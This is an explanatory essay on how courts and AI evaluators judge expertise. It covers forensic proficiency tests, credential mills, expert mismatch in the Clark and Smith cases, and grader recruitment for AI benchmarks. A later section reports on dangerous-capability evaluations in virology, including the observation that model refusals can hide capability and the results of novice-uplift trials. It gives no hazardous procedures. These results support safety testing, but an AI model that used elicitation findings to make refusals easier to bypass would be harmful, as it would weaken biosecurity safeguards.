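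In handwriting comparison, credentialed experts have not always outperformed laypeople. *The Proficiency of Experts* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2018) cites a 1987 test in which professional document examiners and laypeople who worked through the same material were each right 52% of the time. Some later studies found that examiners make fewer mistakes than laypeople, but another found that examiners detected 55% of forgeries and laypeople 57%. Document examiners may well be skilled at some of their tasks, but a court could not tell from a witness's certificate whether that witness had the skill.

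### Why courts seldom ask how accurate an expert is

Rule 702 sets a low bar for qualifying as an expert because it lists several ways to qualify and a witness needs only one. The rulemakers' note from 2000 says that experience alone may be enough. A rule that demanded a degree would exclude a mechanic who has rebuilt a thousand gearboxes, even though the mechanic may know more about why one failed than an engineering professor does. One federal appeals court called the idea that *Daubert* requires particular credentials "radically unsound".

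Judges rarely ask for anything in place of the degree. The witness recites his training and career, and the judge moves on to the method. In *United States v. Vargas* (2006), an appeals court called a fingerprint examiner's qualifications "considerable". The examiner had taken two FBI courses and some others, had worked in the field for twenty years, and had qualified as an expert in more than a hundred earlier cases. None of this measures how often the examiner was right, and the earlier cases show only that other judges had applied the same low standard.

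When judges do look at test results, they mostly treat them as evidence about the technique, not the witness. A federal court held in *United States v. Shea* (1997) that Rule 702 is concerned with the validity of the test "rather than the proficiency of the tester". That makes sense for a machine that identifies a drug, but much less for fingerprint comparison, where the result depends mostly on an examiner judging by eye whether two prints are alike enough.

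Lawyers also have trouble getting proficiency test results. In federal civil cases an expert must disclose publications, fees and past testimony, but not necessarily test scores, and judges have often refused criminal defendants' requests for them. In *State v. Proctor* (2004), South Carolina's highest court held that it did not matter that the defence never saw the DNA analysts' scores. The court reasoned that even if laboratory errors weakened the DNA statistic by 90%, the odds of a chance match would still be 1 in 450 million among white people.

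The court's arithmetic was wrong. A false match can occur because two people share a DNA profile or because the laboratory made a mistake, so the chance of a false match is roughly the sum of the two chances. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons, the total is about 1 in 1,000, whether one person in a million or one in a billion has the profile. The error rate that the court considered immaterial could therefore have accounted for almost all of the risk of a false match.

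Judge Louis Pollak, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania, came closer than most judges to requiring evidence of accuracy. In 2002 he barred FBI examiners from telling a jury that fingerprints matched, partly because nobody had established the method's error rate. The government asked him to reconsider, and its main witness testified that FBI examiners had made errors on fewer than 1% of test items. A former Scotland Yard examiner said that if he gave his own experts such tests, "they'd fall about laughing". Pollak agreed that the tests were too easy but reversed his ruling, in part because he had no evidence that the error rate was unacceptably high. As Garrett and Mitchell point out, this reasoning gives examiners little reason to take a harder test, and defendants cannot make them take one.

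### The case for testing experts

Garrett and Mitchell, both law professors, want judges to treat expertise and proficiency as the same thing. Their argument has four premises:

1. The law lets experts give opinions because they can do something that jurors cannot, so an expert has to perform better than a layperson.
2. Credentials and experience are only indirect evidence of performance, and often poor evidence. Research on expertise has found little association between how long people have done a job and how well they do it.
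3. Many experts rely on judgement that nobody else can inspect. Another chemist can repeat a drug analysis step by step, but no one can repeat the moment at which an examiner decides that two prints match. The way to find out how accurate such a "black-box" expert is, is to give the expert cases with known answers.
4. Such tests are possible wherever answers can be right or wrong. If a witness says that a body of knowledge supports an opinion, someone can write questions about that knowledge.

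They conclude that judges should ask for test results before accepting a black-box expert, require that the expert at least outperform both chance and laypeople, and let the jury hear the scores. They believe Rule 702 already allows this, because the rule lists ways of gaining expertise but need not be read as making any one of them sufficient.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is largely right. DNA testing exposed some black-box errors without any proficiency test, as in the hair cases, but only after people had spent years in prison.

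To show what courts were missing, Garrett and Mitchell collected the results of 39 fingerprint tests that a commercial provider, Collaborative Testing Services, ran between 1995 and 2016. On average, 7% of participants linked at least one print to the wrong person. The figure ranged from zero, in a test only 31 people took, to 23%.

These percentages are the share of people who made at least one mistake, not the share of comparisons that were wrong. If 7% of people make at least one false match over 12 prints, the rate per print is about 0.6%. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that an error rate above 1% could mean several wrong conclusions per examiner each year, but that would follow only from a rate per comparison. Still, even the lower rate disproves examiners' long-standing claim in court that their method was infallible.

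### Objections to testing

Many fields have no proficiency tests, so most doctors, engineers and accountants could not testify if judges began requiring scores now. Garrett and Mitchell argue that the tests are missing because nobody has required them, and they cite medical laboratories as an example. Congress made testing compulsory for some laboratories in 1967 and for nearly all of them in 1988, after newspapers reported that laboratories were missing cervical cancers. People who read cervical smears must now score at least 90%. Those who fail twice need retraining, and the laboratory must re-examine their casework. After a third failure, they must stop reading smears until they complete further training and another test.

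Proficiency testing is a good way to qualify experts for tasks that recur and have answers someone can check. It works less well for a doctor who testifies that a drug caused one patient's illness, because the true cause may never be known. An examiner could test the doctor on other patients whose diagnoses later became certain, but those cases are probably easier. Strictly requiring a test score would also most burden injured plaintiffs and poor defendants, who would have to find and pay one of the few specialists who had one.

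A second objection is that the tests do not resemble casework. The fingerprint participants knew they were taking a test, had no time limit and could consult colleagues, and the prints were usually clearer than those from real crime scenes. The provider's president said he was under commercial pressure to make the tests easier. Garrett and Mitchell respond that these conditions should make participants perform better than they do in ordinary work, so the error rates on the tests are a lower bound for casework.

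That reply is mostly convincing, though some people may take less care over an exercise than over a real case. One participant wrote on the test form that they hadn't known the cast of the television series *Glee* were criminals. The reply also holds only for poor scores, because a perfect score on an easy test proves little. In *United States v. Monteiro* (2006), the judge learned that none of 255 participants had made a mistake on a cartridge-case test, and she observed that the technique might be foolproof or the test "somewhat elementary".

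Good practitioners may also refuse to be tested. A surgeon with a full clinic gains nothing from an examination, and opposing lawyers could quote a bad score for the rest of her career. Garrett and Mitchell reply that this is a problem only while testing is voluntary. If courts required scores, or let the other side tell jurors that an untested expert's accuracy is unknown, an expert who refused would lose work. That should persuade forensic examiners, who depend on the courts for their living, but the surgeon can stop testifying. Anyone who recruits busy specialists to grade AI answers for a few hours a week has the same problem, and should probably expect to pay them for the time the test takes.

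### When experience produces skill

Almost every expert's CV lists years in practice. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when that experience is a good sign. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how people such as firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure. Although the two psychologists came from rival schools, they agreed that experience leads to reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that the signs a person can observe reliably indicate what happens next, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

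A fire commander who suspects that a floor is unsafe soon learns whether it gives way. People who forecast political events many years ahead have neither reliable cues nor prompt feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists predicted such events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The forensic expert who claimed an error rate of zero because every defendant had been convicted relied on similar feedback. Neither man had reason to doubt himself, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence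 is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

Forensic examiners seldom find out whether they were right, so the twenty years of experience in *Vargas* are weaker evidence of skill than they sound. Doctors find out more often, at least with illnesses that soon get better or worse. But a doctor who grades a chatbot's reply to an invented patient never learns what would have happened to that patient, and could grade a thousand replies without improving. An organiser could supply some of this feedback by telling graders which items with known answers they got wrong.

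The article synthesizes earlier research. It sets no threshold for how regular an environment must be, so people can claim that their own profession qualifies.

### A certificate for $495

Some credentials require a test that hardly anyone fails. In 2011 Leah Bartos, a journalism student with no background in forensics, paid $495 for an online course from the American College of Forensic Examiners. She watched about 90 minutes of video and answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the study materials at hand. The correct answer to a question about what a witness should not do was to cross your arms and joke with the jury. She passed, and two days later the college asked for her CV, diploma and references. It did not contact the references, and less than an hour after she sent the documents it told her she could call herself a Certified Forensic Consultant.

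ProPublica published her account in April 2012 as *No Forensic Background, No Problem*. It also described a house cat whose owner had obtained credentials for it ten years earlier under the name Zoe D. Katz. The college's founder, Robert O'Block, replied that the college had certified a human being who used fraudulent credentials, and that it had since tightened its checks. He described Bartos's course as entry level and said that only a judge can decide who is an expert. In its official statement, the college (ACFEI) called the criticism "terribly misguided" and said that it had never awarded degrees.

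However, the college's website told customers that the certificate added weight to a person's testimony, and at least one witness used a certificate from the college that way. Steven Hayne, the Mississippi pathologist who performed the autopsy in Kennedy Brewer's case and called in a dentist to examine the supposed bite marks, testified in 2010 that he was board certified in four fields, including forensic pathology. ProPublica found that two of these certifications came from the American Board of Pathology, which the profession regards as the gold standard. For forensic pathology, he relied on ACFEI and an association of neurological and orthopaedic surgeons. A juror hearing this list would have had no reason to think that some certifications were worth less than others.

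Bartos's certificate does very little to separate good experts from bad ones. A former president of the college put the failure rate at under 1%, while the college said that 86% of candidates pass. The college's members included some of the best-known people in forensic science, so holding the certificate does not mean that someone is incompetent. Bartos never tried to use hers in court, so her story does not show that a judge would have accepted her.

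If half of all candidates are competent and all of them pass, an overall pass rate of 86% means that 36 of every 50 incompetent candidates pass too. In that case, 58% of certificate holders would be competent, compared with 50% of applicants. If the pass rate were 99%, only 50.5% of certificate holders would be competent.

A credential with a high pass rate can still be rigorous. Doctors who take a specialist exam, for example, have already completed medical school and years of supervised work, which removed many weaker candidates. Judging a credential requires knowing how many unsuitable people the whole qualification process keeps out, and that information is hard to find for most certificates.

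Professional embarrassment may eventually help keep credentialing organizations in check. *Shake Up Inside Forensic Credentialing Organization* (Bartos, 2014) reported that ACFEI had quietly put its forensic accounting division up for sale and that the division's entire advisory board had resigned in response.

### How AI evaluations recruit and check experts

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews evaluations of 39 systems that people use together with a language model. It notes that an "expert" may be a professional in the field, such as a doctor who assesses a clinical tool, or an online worker who has passed a researcher's qualification test. A worker who has passed a demanding test of the actual task has demonstrated more proficiency at it than a doctor who has taken no such test.

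Forum AI, a company that builds automated graders from expert opinion, selects people mainly by their careers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company interviewed senior figures, such as former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and financial executives, to work out what a good answer looks like. The company recruited others, such as tenured scholars and journalists who had covered one subject for decades, to label the answers it uses to calibrate its graders. It prefers people whose conclusions are regularly challenged by others, which is a sensible way to look for the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein had in mind.

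Every candidate for a panel also completes entry exercises, some of which have scores assigned in advance. The company uses them to check how thorough and disciplined a candidate's reasoning is, not whether the candidate's answers match its own. This is defensible for judging whether a news summary is politically neutral, since requiring matching answers would select people who share the company's views. Ignoring whether answers match would be a mistake on a question about drug doses, because a candidate can reason fluently and still be wrong. Since some exercises are already scored, the company could report how often its experts got the factual ones right.

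Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein in support of their approach, and suggest that medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning arguably include important tasks that meet the two conditions. But Kahneman and Klein summarise a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the occupations in which experienced people performed poorly. He listed doctors among both the occupations with good performance and those with poor performance. Some tasks within these professions may still meet the conditions, but someone would have to show this for each task.

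Larger projects often get their graders through data-labelling firms, which hire contractors online to write and mark material for AI developers. These firms first have to establish who each contractor is. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reported that at least 100 Facebook groups sold access to real and fake contractor accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters asked about them. The leading labelling firms ban such sales and say they have safeguards.

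AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover test of one of those safeguards. A dealer started opening an account on Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI. He used a Spanish phone number and a residential proxy, which made him appear to be connecting from a home in Spain. Outlier texted the number and then asked for photo identification, at which point AlgorithmWatch ended the experiment.

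Nobody therefore knows whether the identity check would have stopped this dealer. It would not stop someone who registers honestly, passes every check and then sells the login. The buyer might be capable of the work, but any degree or licence on the account belongs to somebody else. These reports concern AI-training work in general and do not show how many doctors or lawyers on a published benchmark are impostors. They are still a reason for an organiser to repeat identity checks during the work, not only at registration.

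Closer checks on contractors can also put their privacy at risk. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that Mercor, a startup that has supplied contractors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, faced several lawsuits in 2026. According to the blog Law in Action, the plaintiffs say that a data breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. One suit also alleges that Mercor unlawfully shared background checks with its partners. If the allegations are accurate, Mercor had detailed information about its contractors' identities and what they did on their computers. Such information is useful for detecting impostors, but it doesn't show a developer how often a genuine contractor marks an answer correctly.

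### Do credentialed graders do better?

The obvious way to test whether credentials matter would be to give the same AI answers to graders with and without them, and compare both groups' grades with independently established verdicts. Published examples are hard to find. Ma and colleagues cite a 2009 study for the claim that specialists judge more reliably than non-specialists, but that study was about website accessibility.

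The closest recent work is *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), in which scientists assessed a model's answers to questions about papers they had written. One question was how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. A model developer and a scientist both noticed that the answer left out important information, but only the scientist noticed that it got the order of the tests wrong.

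That is one example, not a measured difference, and few graders will ever know their material as well as a paper's author does. Even these scientists overlooked problems, and a structured list of error types appeared to help the ten who used it find what they had missed, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. A checklist may therefore be a cheaper improvement than a more distinguished panel, though the study didn't compare the two.

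It is also hard to say how often researchers report their evaluators' qualifications. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey of research on computer-generated text, which found that only 28% of studies used subject experts as evaluators. That figure doesn't show how many studies described their evaluators' qualifications.

### Using credentials to narrow the pool

A credential is still worth asking for, because no test is perfect and the reliability of a pass depends on who takes the test. Suppose 90% of competent graders pass a test, along with 10% of incompetent ones. If 1,000 members of the general public take it and 50 are competent, 45 competent and 95 incompetent people pass, so only 32% of those who pass are competent. If the organiser instead tests 1,000 licensed doctors, half of whom are competent graders, 450 competent and 50 incompetent people pass, and the share rises to 90%.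 These numbers are invented, but in general a credential that is weak evidence by itself can make a test result far more informative.

An organiser who relies on a credential has to confirm it with the body that issued it, since a scanned certificate may belong to someone else. It also helps if the issuer can revoke the credential. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge who had a main role in writing the National Academy of Sciences' 2009 report, told ProPublica that real certification programmes train people, give serious tests and revoke the licences of those who fail or do something wrong. A doctor whose medical board can revoke their licence has much more to lose than a grader whose only credential is a line on a CV.

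Narrowing the pool by credentials also excludes capable people with a different background, such as a nurse who has spent years answering the questions patients now ask chatbots. If the test is hard enough that few incompetent people pass, the organiser can safely let the nurse take it too.

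## Matching the evaluator's field to the question

Match of field is how well an expert's competence fits the question they are asked. A credential or test score shows competence at a particular kind of work, but a lawyer or evaluation organiser may ask about something else. The asbestos specialist in *Braun v. Lorillard* was competent with building materials, but the court needed to know about human lung tissue.

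A mismatch between an expert's field and the question is harder to notice than incompetence, because the expert's reputation may be well deserved. It tends to arise partway through testimony, when a witness who has answered several questions from his own field accepts one from another. A judge who considers the witness's field only when approving his CV at the start will miss this.

### Roy Meadow and the chance of two cot deaths

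Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, one in December 1996 and the other in January 1998. Prosecutors charged her with murdering both. At her trial in 1999 they called Sir Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician known for his research on parents who harm their children. He gave his opinion on the medical findings, which was within his field. He also told the jury how likely a family like the Clarks was to have two cot deaths, which are sudden, unexplained deaths of babies.

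Meadow took his starting figure from a large study of infant deaths in England. The researchers had estimated the risk of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for families in which nobody smokes, someone has a job and the mother is over 26. Meadow squared it:

1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million

With roughly 700,000 births a year in Britain, that would mean one such family every hundred years or so.

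Squaring the figure is correct only if the two deaths are independent, meaning that the first does not change the chance of the second. Otherwise, the chance of the first must be multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. Brothers share many of their genes and usually a home, so an unknown inherited or environmental cause could put both at risk. If one cot death made another ten times as likely, the chance of the second would be 1 in 854 and the chance of both about 1 in 7.3 million. Meadow also counted only the family features that lowered the risk, leaving out that both babies were boys, who die this way more often than girls.

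Even a correct figure would have been the chance that a family picked in advance goes on to have two cot deaths, not the chance that Clark was innocent. Two babies had already died, and the jurors had to choose between explanations that were all very unlikely beforehand, since hardly any mothers murder two of their babies either. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about nine to one. If those were the only two possibilities, about 90% of such pairs of deaths would be natural, before considering the medical evidence. A juror who took 1 in 73 million for the chance of innocence, a mistake statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy, would have been wrong by a factor of more than 60 million.

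The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two. At her first appeal, in 2000, the judges accepted that the statistic was flawed but upheld the convictions because they thought the other evidence overwhelming. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because the prosecution's pathologist, Alan Williams, had not disclosed laboratory results that showed bacteria in samples from Harry's body. The jury had therefore never heard evidence that Harry might have died of an infection. People often attribute Clark's release to the flawed statistic instead. The court said it would probably have allowed the appeal on that ground too if the lawyers had fully argued it.

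Meadow was an expert in paediatrics, so the judge could have let him testify about the medical findings and left the probability to a statistician. The General Medical Council struck him off the medical register in 2005, but the courts reversed this the next year, holding that his honest mistake was not serious professional misconduct. Organisers of AI evaluations can make the trial court's mistake of letting an expert answer a question outside their field. A doctor who has carefully graded 200 of a chatbot's answers is an authority on those answers, but estimating how many of its million users will come to harm takes a different kind of expert.

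### Charles Smith and paediatric forensic pathology

Unlike paediatrics and statistics, paediatric and forensic pathology are so close that for years hardly anyone noticed the gap between them in the case of Charles Smith. He was a paediatric pathologist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Paediatric pathologists study disease in children, mostly to help doctors treat them. Forensic pathologists work out how someone died when the death may be a crime, which involves telling injuries from changes after death and explaining to a court how certain the findings are. Smith had no formal training or certification in forensic pathology, yet in 1992 he became director of a new unit for suspicious child deaths, and police, prosecutors and judges came to treat him as Ontario's leading expert on such deaths.

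Forensic pathologists from outside the province later reviewed 45 of his cases and disagreed with his conclusions in 20. Courts had found someone guilty in 12 of those 20. William Mullins-Johnson, for example, spent about 12 years in prison for the murder of his four-year-old niece, who may well have died of natural causes. The provincial government appointed Stephen Goudge, an appeal court judge, to lead a public inquiry, which reported in October 2008.

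One case Goudge examined was that of Sharon, a seven-year-old girl. Smith concluded that someone had stabbed her many times, and police charged her mother with murder. Other experts later attributed many of the wounds to a dog, and prosecutors dropped the charge. Smith had seen only one or two stabbing cases and about as many dog-bite cases, but he did not make this clear in court. His general reputation became a weaker guide to his competence as the question narrowed, and even a certificate in forensic pathology might not have guaranteed that he was qualified to tell stab wounds from dog bites.

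Smith's supervisors, Ontario's chief coroner and his deputy, were not forensic pathologists either. They judged him largely by his standing, which grew with each case they gave him. Lack of training was not the only problem. Goudge also found that Smith was disorganised, overstated his conclusions and had at one time believed that his job was to help the prosecution. Better-trained supervisors would probably have noticed those faults sooner. Goudge recommended that judges define the subject of an expert's testimony at the outset and keep the expert to it.

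### Rules that require the same specialty

Some American states require expert witnesses in medical malpractice suits to work in the defendant's field. The patient usually needs a doctor to testify that the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done. If the defendant is a specialist, Michigan requires this witness to have the same specialty, and the same board certification if the defendant holds one. The witness must also have spent most of their working time in the year before the incident practising or teaching that specialty. Arizona has a similar law. Florida used to accept a "same or similar" specialty but has required the same one since 2013.

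Such rules make sense because a brain surgeon at a university hospital may know far more about headaches than a family doctor but have little idea what a family doctor with ten minutes and no scanner should do. The rules also keep out witnesses who have given up medicine to testify for a living.

They can be too strict, however. In *Baker v. University Physicians Healthcare* (2013), a 17-year-old died after treatment for blood clots. Her doctor specialised in children's cancers and blood disorders, and her family's expert in the same diseases in adults. Arizona's Supreme Court held that the expert did not qualify. A clot in a 17-year-old is presumably much like one in a 19-year-old, so the court relied on the specialty's label where a closer look at the medicine might have led to a different decision.

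Critics object that the rules shrink the pool of witnesses. A small subspecialty may have a few hundred members, many of whom know each other and would rather not testify against a colleague. This mainly burdens patients, who have to find an expert before their case can go ahead. The rules can also shield a specialty from outside criticism, because if all its members share a dangerous habit, nobody outside the specialty is allowed to testify against it. A similar rule for forensic evidence would have allowed only bite-mark analysts to assess bite-mark evidence. The most useful criticism of a doubtful method often comes from people who have no stake in it, such as statisticians.

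The right evaluator depends on the question. An insider can best say what competent members of a specialty do, but someone trained in research methods is often better placed to say whether those practices work. An AI evaluation may need both. A cardiologist can judge whether a model's advice on chest pain matches what a good cardiologist would give, but has no special authority on whether the test questions fairly represent what patients ask. The choice of specialty can also affect the score, since general practitioners and specialists may disagree about the same answer.

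### What a test for dangerous capabilities requires

Evaluators with the right expertise are hardest to find when the question is whether a model could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. If a model explains why an experiment with a virus failed, an evaluator needs to know virology to check the explanation, and needs hands-on laboratory experience to judge whether the advice would work, because much of what makes experiments succeed is not in textbooks. Evaluating a model's help with a network attack similarly requires experience working on real networks.

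Evaluators also need skill in testing models, particularly in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Models often refuse questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, compared a new model with two older ones, it found that the older models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in certain biology tests but scored higher than the new model on the questions they answered. A virologist who marked refusals as wrong answers could have mistakenly concluded that the older models were weaker.

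Some evaluations also require a security clearance. Much of what governments know about nuclear weapons is secret, so an evaluator without clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct. Even a cleared evaluator may be unable to tell colleagues why an answer is wrong. Very few people have a clearance, a laboratory career and experience of testing AI models, so an organiser who requires all three in one person may find nobody.

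### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is a careful attempt to match experts to questions. Each question describes a problem in laboratory work with viruses, often with an image, and the person or model taking the test has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research behind them wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The organisers then removed questions that failed review or that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. They also left out a small amount of material they considered too hazardous.

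To get a human baseline, SecureBio asked each virologist to name the areas he or she knew best and tailored a set of questions to them. Virology is a broad field, and someone who has spent years on one family of methods may never have used another, so randomly assigned questions would probably have lowered the human scores and made the models look better by comparison.

Even on questions matched to their expertise, the virologists averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those percentages come from different sets of questions, but SecureBio made a better comparison using each virologist's own set, and o3 outperformed 94% of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already outperformed the median virologist in February 2024, more than a year before the results came out.

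The virologists may know more virology than their score of 22% suggests, because the marking was strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question has between four and ten statements, and a person must pick out all the true ones to get any credit. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all of a set of five right only about 22% of the time, because 0.74 to the fifth power is about 0.22. At 85% per statement, the score doubles to 44%. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the mistakes as independent, as Meadow did with the deaths. But it suggests that o3 and the virologists were closer in accuracy on individual statements than their overall scores imply.

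The matching also has a weakness, because it relied on the virologists' own descriptions of their expertise. Some may have claimed an area they had worked in years ago, which would make the baseline lower than that of true specialists. An organiser could check by also giving each expert a few questions outside their declared areas. If experts score no better inside their areas than outside, either the matching has failed or the areas are not really distinct.

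Newer models have moved well ahead. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. That model also outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed Beam among the highest scorers on the questions without images. According to the same report, a score of 31% on a related test about human pathogens beats the median expert answering questions in their own area. The models that Zhang and colleagues ran on that test averaged 41%.

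These results show whether a model's advice on laboratory problems agrees with that of specialists, which virologists are qualified to judge. But officials usually want to know whether the model would enable an untrained person to do dangerous work.

### Does good advice make novices capable?

Human-uplift trials address the officials' question more directly by comparing how people perform with and without an AI model. Zhang and colleagues gave biology problems to 57 novices. For each task, they had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. Ten novices, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, took the written tests and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did longer tasks, mostly programming, and each worked under only one condition. Across all the tests, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more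 than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored higher than the experts.

| Who answered | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 5.1% | Up to 90 minutes a task |
| Virologists | 22.1% | Questions matched to their areas |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | Up to 90 minutes a task |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | Whole test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | About 54% | Tested before general release |

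The comparison between novices and experts is less impressive than it looks because the novices had at least three times as long and better tools. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. AI's measured effect on the novices is more reliable because their time limit was the same with and without it.

On most of the tests, the best models did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 25.3% and the best model scored 49.2%. The novices evidently did not get the most out of the models, or sometimes rejected good answers. They were also overconfident. When participants with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time. This matters for choosing testers as well as for estimating risk, because an evaluation may understate what a model can do if the tester is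 poor at using models, however well the tester knows biology.

All of this work took place on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus, using a safe stand-in. They had no protocols or human help and had to choose their own materials. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

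Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

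The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. So few people completed the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high score on written questions as a measure of what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

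The trial also tested how well experts could predict its results. Before the results came in, the researchers surveyed subject specialists and people with a strong record in forecasting, who predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the second was about five times the actual rate. The researchers had also expected novices to find growing cells difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Specialists know how to do this work themselves, but they probably seldom watch untrained people attempt it alone. Laboratory experience is therefore a weak qualification for predicting how well a novice will do.

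### Subject experts who do not know AI, and the reverse

If few evaluators have every skill, organisers could teach subject experts about AI. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows why this takes time. Szymanski spent 12 weeks inside a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers wanted an AI model to grade the chatbot's answers, so they held three 90-minute workshops at which experts on teaching helped write the grading criteria.

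The experts had to judge whether the criteria would lead the automated grader to good verdicts, but they often thought instead about how they would like the chatbot itself to behave. One said it took "a minute to figure out what we were actually doing". Examples of the grader's scores and explanations made the idea clearer. One expert wanted to change the wording of a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed, but the workshop did not allow this.

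Later the team asked experts to rate whole conversations by hand, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over. They reasoned that the workshops had given them a fair idea of how the experts would apply the criteria. They may have been right, but they had earlier said that they were not experts in teaching and could not write good criteria by themselves. This was one small team at one university, and Szymanski and colleagues did not measure whether the developers' ratings were worse. The pressures on the team are common, though, because experts are expensive and get bored, while developers are readily available.

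AI researchers also grade work outside their own field. *Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes long reviews of scientific literature. Three "domain experts", all AI researchers, ranked its reviews against those of rival systems on 30 topics, without knowing which system had written which. All three ranked every topic, including nine outside computer science, such as the discovery of battery materials.

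In an appendix, Xu and colleagues explain that "domain experts" means people with experience in AI and in assessing literature reviews, and that they did not recruit a specialist for each topic. They did not ask the evaluators to check every technical claim. An AI researcher can reasonably judge whether a review of battery research is well organised and complete, but someone with expertise in chemistry would need to judge whether it describes the chemistry correctly.

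In individual judgements against the only rival that covered all the topics, the evaluators preferred the new system 53 times out of 63 on computer science and 27 out of 27 on the other subjects. The new system may simply have been better on those other subjects, or the evaluators may have been less able to spot errors of substance there and relied more on qualities that anyone can see, such as the figures, where the rival was weak. Nobody can tell which from the rankings, so the unanimous result calls for caution. A reader who saw only that the experts agreed might have taken it as especially strong evidence.

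### Mixed teams, narrow remits and statements of scope

The most complete remedy is to put people from different fields on one team. After the Clark case and others like it, a British working group led by the barrister Helena Kennedy recommended in 2004 that a forensic pathologist and a paediatric pathologist examine suspicious infant deaths together. That arrangement would have supplied the training Smith lacked. SecureBio also combines fields when it evaluates AI. Staff with backgrounds in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned GPT-5.6 Sol by hand, and *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a wider team that also covers machine learning, software engineering and policy. Hong and colleagues consulted advisers from virology, biosecurity and national security on the design of their trial. Under some official rules, evaluation teams are now expected to combine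 technical and subject knowledge.

A mixed team costs more, and its members still have to answer the questions that match their fields. The chatbot team had both developers and teaching experts, but the developers ended up doing the experts' grading. A team can guard against this by recording who made each judgement, so that an outsider can check whether the virologist or the software engineer decided that the laboratory advice was sound. A member with a security clearance may be able to say that an answer is dangerous but not why, so the others have to take it on trust.

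Giving each evaluator a narrow remit, as Goudge recommended for expert witnesses, is much cheaper. The organiser writes down which questions each evaluator may answer and discards answers to any others. This rule would have been enough to exclude Meadow's calculation. But some important questions don't belong to any one field. A virologist may report that a model's advice is correct and an AI specialist that its safeguards are easy to get around, while nobody has the job of deciding what the two findings mean together. In a dangerous-capability test, somebody has to be responsible for that overall judgement. The forecasts in the laboratory trial suggest that it should rest on evidence of what novices actually manage to do.

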